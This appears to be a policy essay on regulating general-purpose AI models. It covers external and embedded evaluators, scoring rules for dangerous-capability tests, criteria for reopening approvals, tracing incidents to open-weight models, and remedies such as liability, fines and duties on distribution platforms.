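The Office plans to score external evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organisations on 15 July. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should know the subject, have the skills to assess systemic risk, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. A public score would make it harder for a developer to hire a weak evaluator unnoticed. But if the developer still chooses among those who qualify, an evaluator that wants more work has a reason not to be the strictest. The Office could instead assign evaluators itself and pay them from a fee on all developers.

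Some evaluators now work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. The European Commission's AI Office is also exploring the idea, and its events include the *European AI Office workshop on embedded evaluations of GPAI models*. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies.

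An embedded evaluator can see failed tests, internal warnings and the reasons for a decision, which an outsider with API access can't. This is especially useful for hosted models, whose filters and access rules keep changing. For an open-weight model, it is mostly useful before publication. But evaluators inside a company may be less independent. Boeing's own employees did much of the FAA's certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people. METR's staff are more independent than Boeing's employees were because they don't work for Anthropic, but the company invited them and could presumably end the arrangement. Martino Lena points out that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute before the model's release, only days before Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to embedded evaluators. A regulator can't rely on access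 that each company is free to grant or refuse.

The White House Accord sets a deadline for hiring auditors but does not yet define what they should check. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Signatories must hire the auditors by 31 December, so the auditors could start work a month before they have common standards to apply.

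Even skilled evaluators can't judge an equivalence claim if the two developers measured different things. GovAI found this problem in evaluations of biological risk. It also found that regulators have little insight into how developers monitor and respond to new findings on biological risk. Its nine recommendations include a standard format for reporting uplift, separate evaluations of trusted-access programmes, and a named response for each capability threshold.

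Small scoring choices can change a result considerably. Martino Lena describes how OpenAI counted refusals as successes when testing GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, on the assumption that the model was able but unwilling. If a model completes 40 of 100 dangerous tasks and refuses another 20, it scores 60 under OpenAI's rule and 40 under a rule that counts refusals as failures. OpenAI's choice is more cautious, but a rival that chose differently would appear safer without being safer. Martino Lena proposes a public list of such choices, where each developer would record its own. For equivalence claims, the regulator should also require both sides to make the same choice.

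### What a reviewer should ask

A reviewer could start with these questions:

- Which requirement does the claim replace, and what harm was that requirement meant to prevent?
- Does the developer compare its model with a fixed limit or with another deployment? If the latter, has anyone measured how well that deployment's safeguards work?
- Which versions does the evidence cover? For a host, these should include fine-tuned and trusted-access versions. For an open-weight developer, they should include the most dangerous version that others could make.
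- Who attacked the safeguards, with how much time, money, skill and access?
- Could one weakness defeat several safeguards at once?
- How wrong could the estimate be, and is the safety margin wide enough to cover the error?
- Which assumptions would invalidate the claim if they turned out false, and who would notice?
- What could the developer still do at that point?

If the answers were good enough, the regulator could write a finding like the FAA's. Here is an invented one for an open-weight model, under the earlier limit of 0.001 successful attacks a year.

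| Part of the finding | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Filter every answer for help with biological weapons |
| Purpose | Keep successful attacks below 0.001 a year |
| Why the developer can't comply | Users can remove the filter |
| Compensating feature | Training data without the relevant virology |
| Evidence | Outside testers spent $1 million trying to restore the knowledge; their best version gives an uplift of 0.00001 |
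| Estimated risk | 50 attackers × 0.00001 = 0.0005 attacks a year |
| Reopen if | Someone restores the knowledge for less than $1 million, or the estimated number of attackers passes 100 |

The uplift would be the weakest entry. No trial is large enough to detect a difference of one in 100,000, so the developer would have to multiply estimates for each stage of an attack, and the reviewer would have to check each estimate. But a critic could see exactly which number to dispute, which most published safety frameworks don't allow.

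### What should reopen a claim

Four kinds of event should make the regulator look again.

| Event | What it changes | What a host can do | What an open-weight developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone finds a new way past the safeguards | The chance of getting dangerous help | Patch or suspend the model | Fix the next version |
| Someone builds a stronger model from the same weights | The uplift | Stop offering fine-tuning, if that was the route | Warn defenders |
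| The reference model loses its approval | The comparison | Tighten the safeguards while it finds another | Find another reference or estimate the risk directly |
| A serious incident occurs | Possibly any estimate | Search its logs and withdraw the model | Help investigators and stop distributing the model |

The regulator should decide in advance what would reopen a claim, because there would be too many jailbreaks to reopen it after each one. In the earlier worked example, the host met its limit as long as fewer than 1.8% of attackers got dangerous help. A bypass that pushed the rate above 1.8% for the year would reopen the host's claim, but one that worked once and exposed nothing useful would not.

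A regulator should reopen a model's approval when anyone, including a rival or a university, demonstrates a stronger derivative of it. For example, if a regulator had approved Z.AI's GLM-5.2 because it was poor at hacking, the regulator should have reopened that approval when GLM-5.3, which has the same base model, scored much higher on hacking.

For a host, losing a reference model is the least urgent case. The Code allows six months to find a replacement, but that is harder to justify when the weights are public, so the regulator could require the developer to pause its own distribution until it has a new reference model.

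Developers have little reason to look for evidence against themselves, so others need to be able to trigger a review. The FAA's order does not restrict who may identify a new issue. Reporting duties are less dependable. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the OpenAI incident at Hugging Face was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be.

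### Tracing an incident to an open model

An incident can reopen a claim only if someone knows which model was involved. The host of a model may have the account details and conversations of criminals who use it, but the developer of an open-weight model has no such records when criminals run it on their own computers. If investigators seize a computer, they might find the weights, and a hidden fingerprint could then identify the original model. But they can rarely tell from a piece of malware or a phishing email which model produced it, and the attackers may have used a modified version or several models in turn.

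Incident records make open models look safer than they are, because investigators can identify the model more often when it is hosted. Suppose hosted and open-weight models each contribute to ten attacks in a year, and investigators identify the model in eight of the hosted cases and two of the open ones. The records would show four times as many attacks with hosted models. A regulator that compared developers by their recorded incidents would penalise hosts for keeping logs that help investigators identify the model.

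Regulators should publish the number of attacks in which AI was involved but nobody identified the model. They should also reopen an open model's approval if independent testers show that the public weights can do what the developer said they couldn't, even if nobody has proved that a particular attacker used the model.

### Remedies for a model that nobody can recall

If a reopened claim fails, the AI Office can order a host to withdraw the model, which ends most of the risk from its users that day. For published weights, the Office can order the developer to stop distributing them and can prevent European companies from offering the model. But private copies remain, and the developer cannot buy them back or repair them as Volkswagen could with its cars.

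Mistaken approvals are therefore much more harmful for open-weight models. Suppose a regulator approves one hosted model and one open-weight model, each with a 5% chance that its true risk is 0.05 attacks a year, fifty times the limit. If the host discovers the error after three months and withdraws its model, the chance of error adds an average of about 0.0006 attacks (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.25). If the open-weight model circulates for five years, the average is 0.0125, twenty times as many.

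One answer is to demand stricter proof before release. In this example, the regulator would have to accept only a one in 400 chance of error for the open-weight model, instead of one in 20, to make the expected harm from mistakes equal. In simple cases, this would only double the number of tests. To show that a failure rate is below 1%, the developer would need about 600 tests without a failure instead of 300. But repeating the same kind of test wouldn't help if the testers had overlooked a method of attack, which is probably a more common source of error than chance. For open weights, the extra effort should go towards different teams, new methods and a wider safety margin.

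This puts a heavier burden on open-weight developers, who can object to it, but their decision to release the weights can't be reversed. Theft of the weights is also irreversible, so a host should have to meet the same stricter standard of proof when it estimates the chance of theft.

Legal liability would come after the harm, but the prospect of a large bill gives a developer reason to guard against risks the regulator has overlooked, and the developer can use private knowledge the regulator lacks. However, the damage may far exceed what the company is worth. In the earlier example, the open-weight model caused an expected 0.05 attacks and $5 billion of damage a year. A developer worth $2 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected cost is at most $100 million a year. If investigators can trace only one attack in five to the model, the cost falls to $20 million, or 0.4% of the expected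 damage. Compulsory insurance could raise the sum available, but insurers would face the same uncertain estimates as the regulator.

New Zealand's experience was similar. Many of the companies responsible for leaky homes had closed by the time the rot appeared, so owners sued the councils that had approved the buildings. In 2011 the national government agreed to pay a quarter of the repair costs for owners who joined a settlement scheme, and participating councils agreed to pay another quarter.

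Daily fines work better against hosts than against open-weight developers. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) describes a US Senate bill that would create an AI Safety Board and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, or about $91 million over a year. A host can stop the penalties by fixing or withdrawing its model. An open-weight developer can take down its own page but can't recall copies already downloaded, so further fines after that wouldn't reduce the risk.

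The third proposal is to put duties on the platforms that distribute and host open models. A platform could check who downloads the most capable models, keep records so that it can warn people who already have a copy, and remove a model when its approval lapses. Cloud companies could also refuse to run that model for customers. MacCarthy argues that American law can reach most of these companies. That is a good reason to think such duties would matter, since they would stop people who depend on a convenient service.

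If the duties made 80% of would-be attackers give up, the risk from the open-weight model in the worked example would fall from 0.05 attacks a year to 0.01, which is still ten times the limit. The remaining 20% would probably include the most capable attackers, so the true reduction might be smaller. Identity checks would also discourage some legitimate users, and a platform that feared penalties might remove harmless models as a precaution. These harms are easier to justify for the few models whose approval has failed than for every model on the platform.
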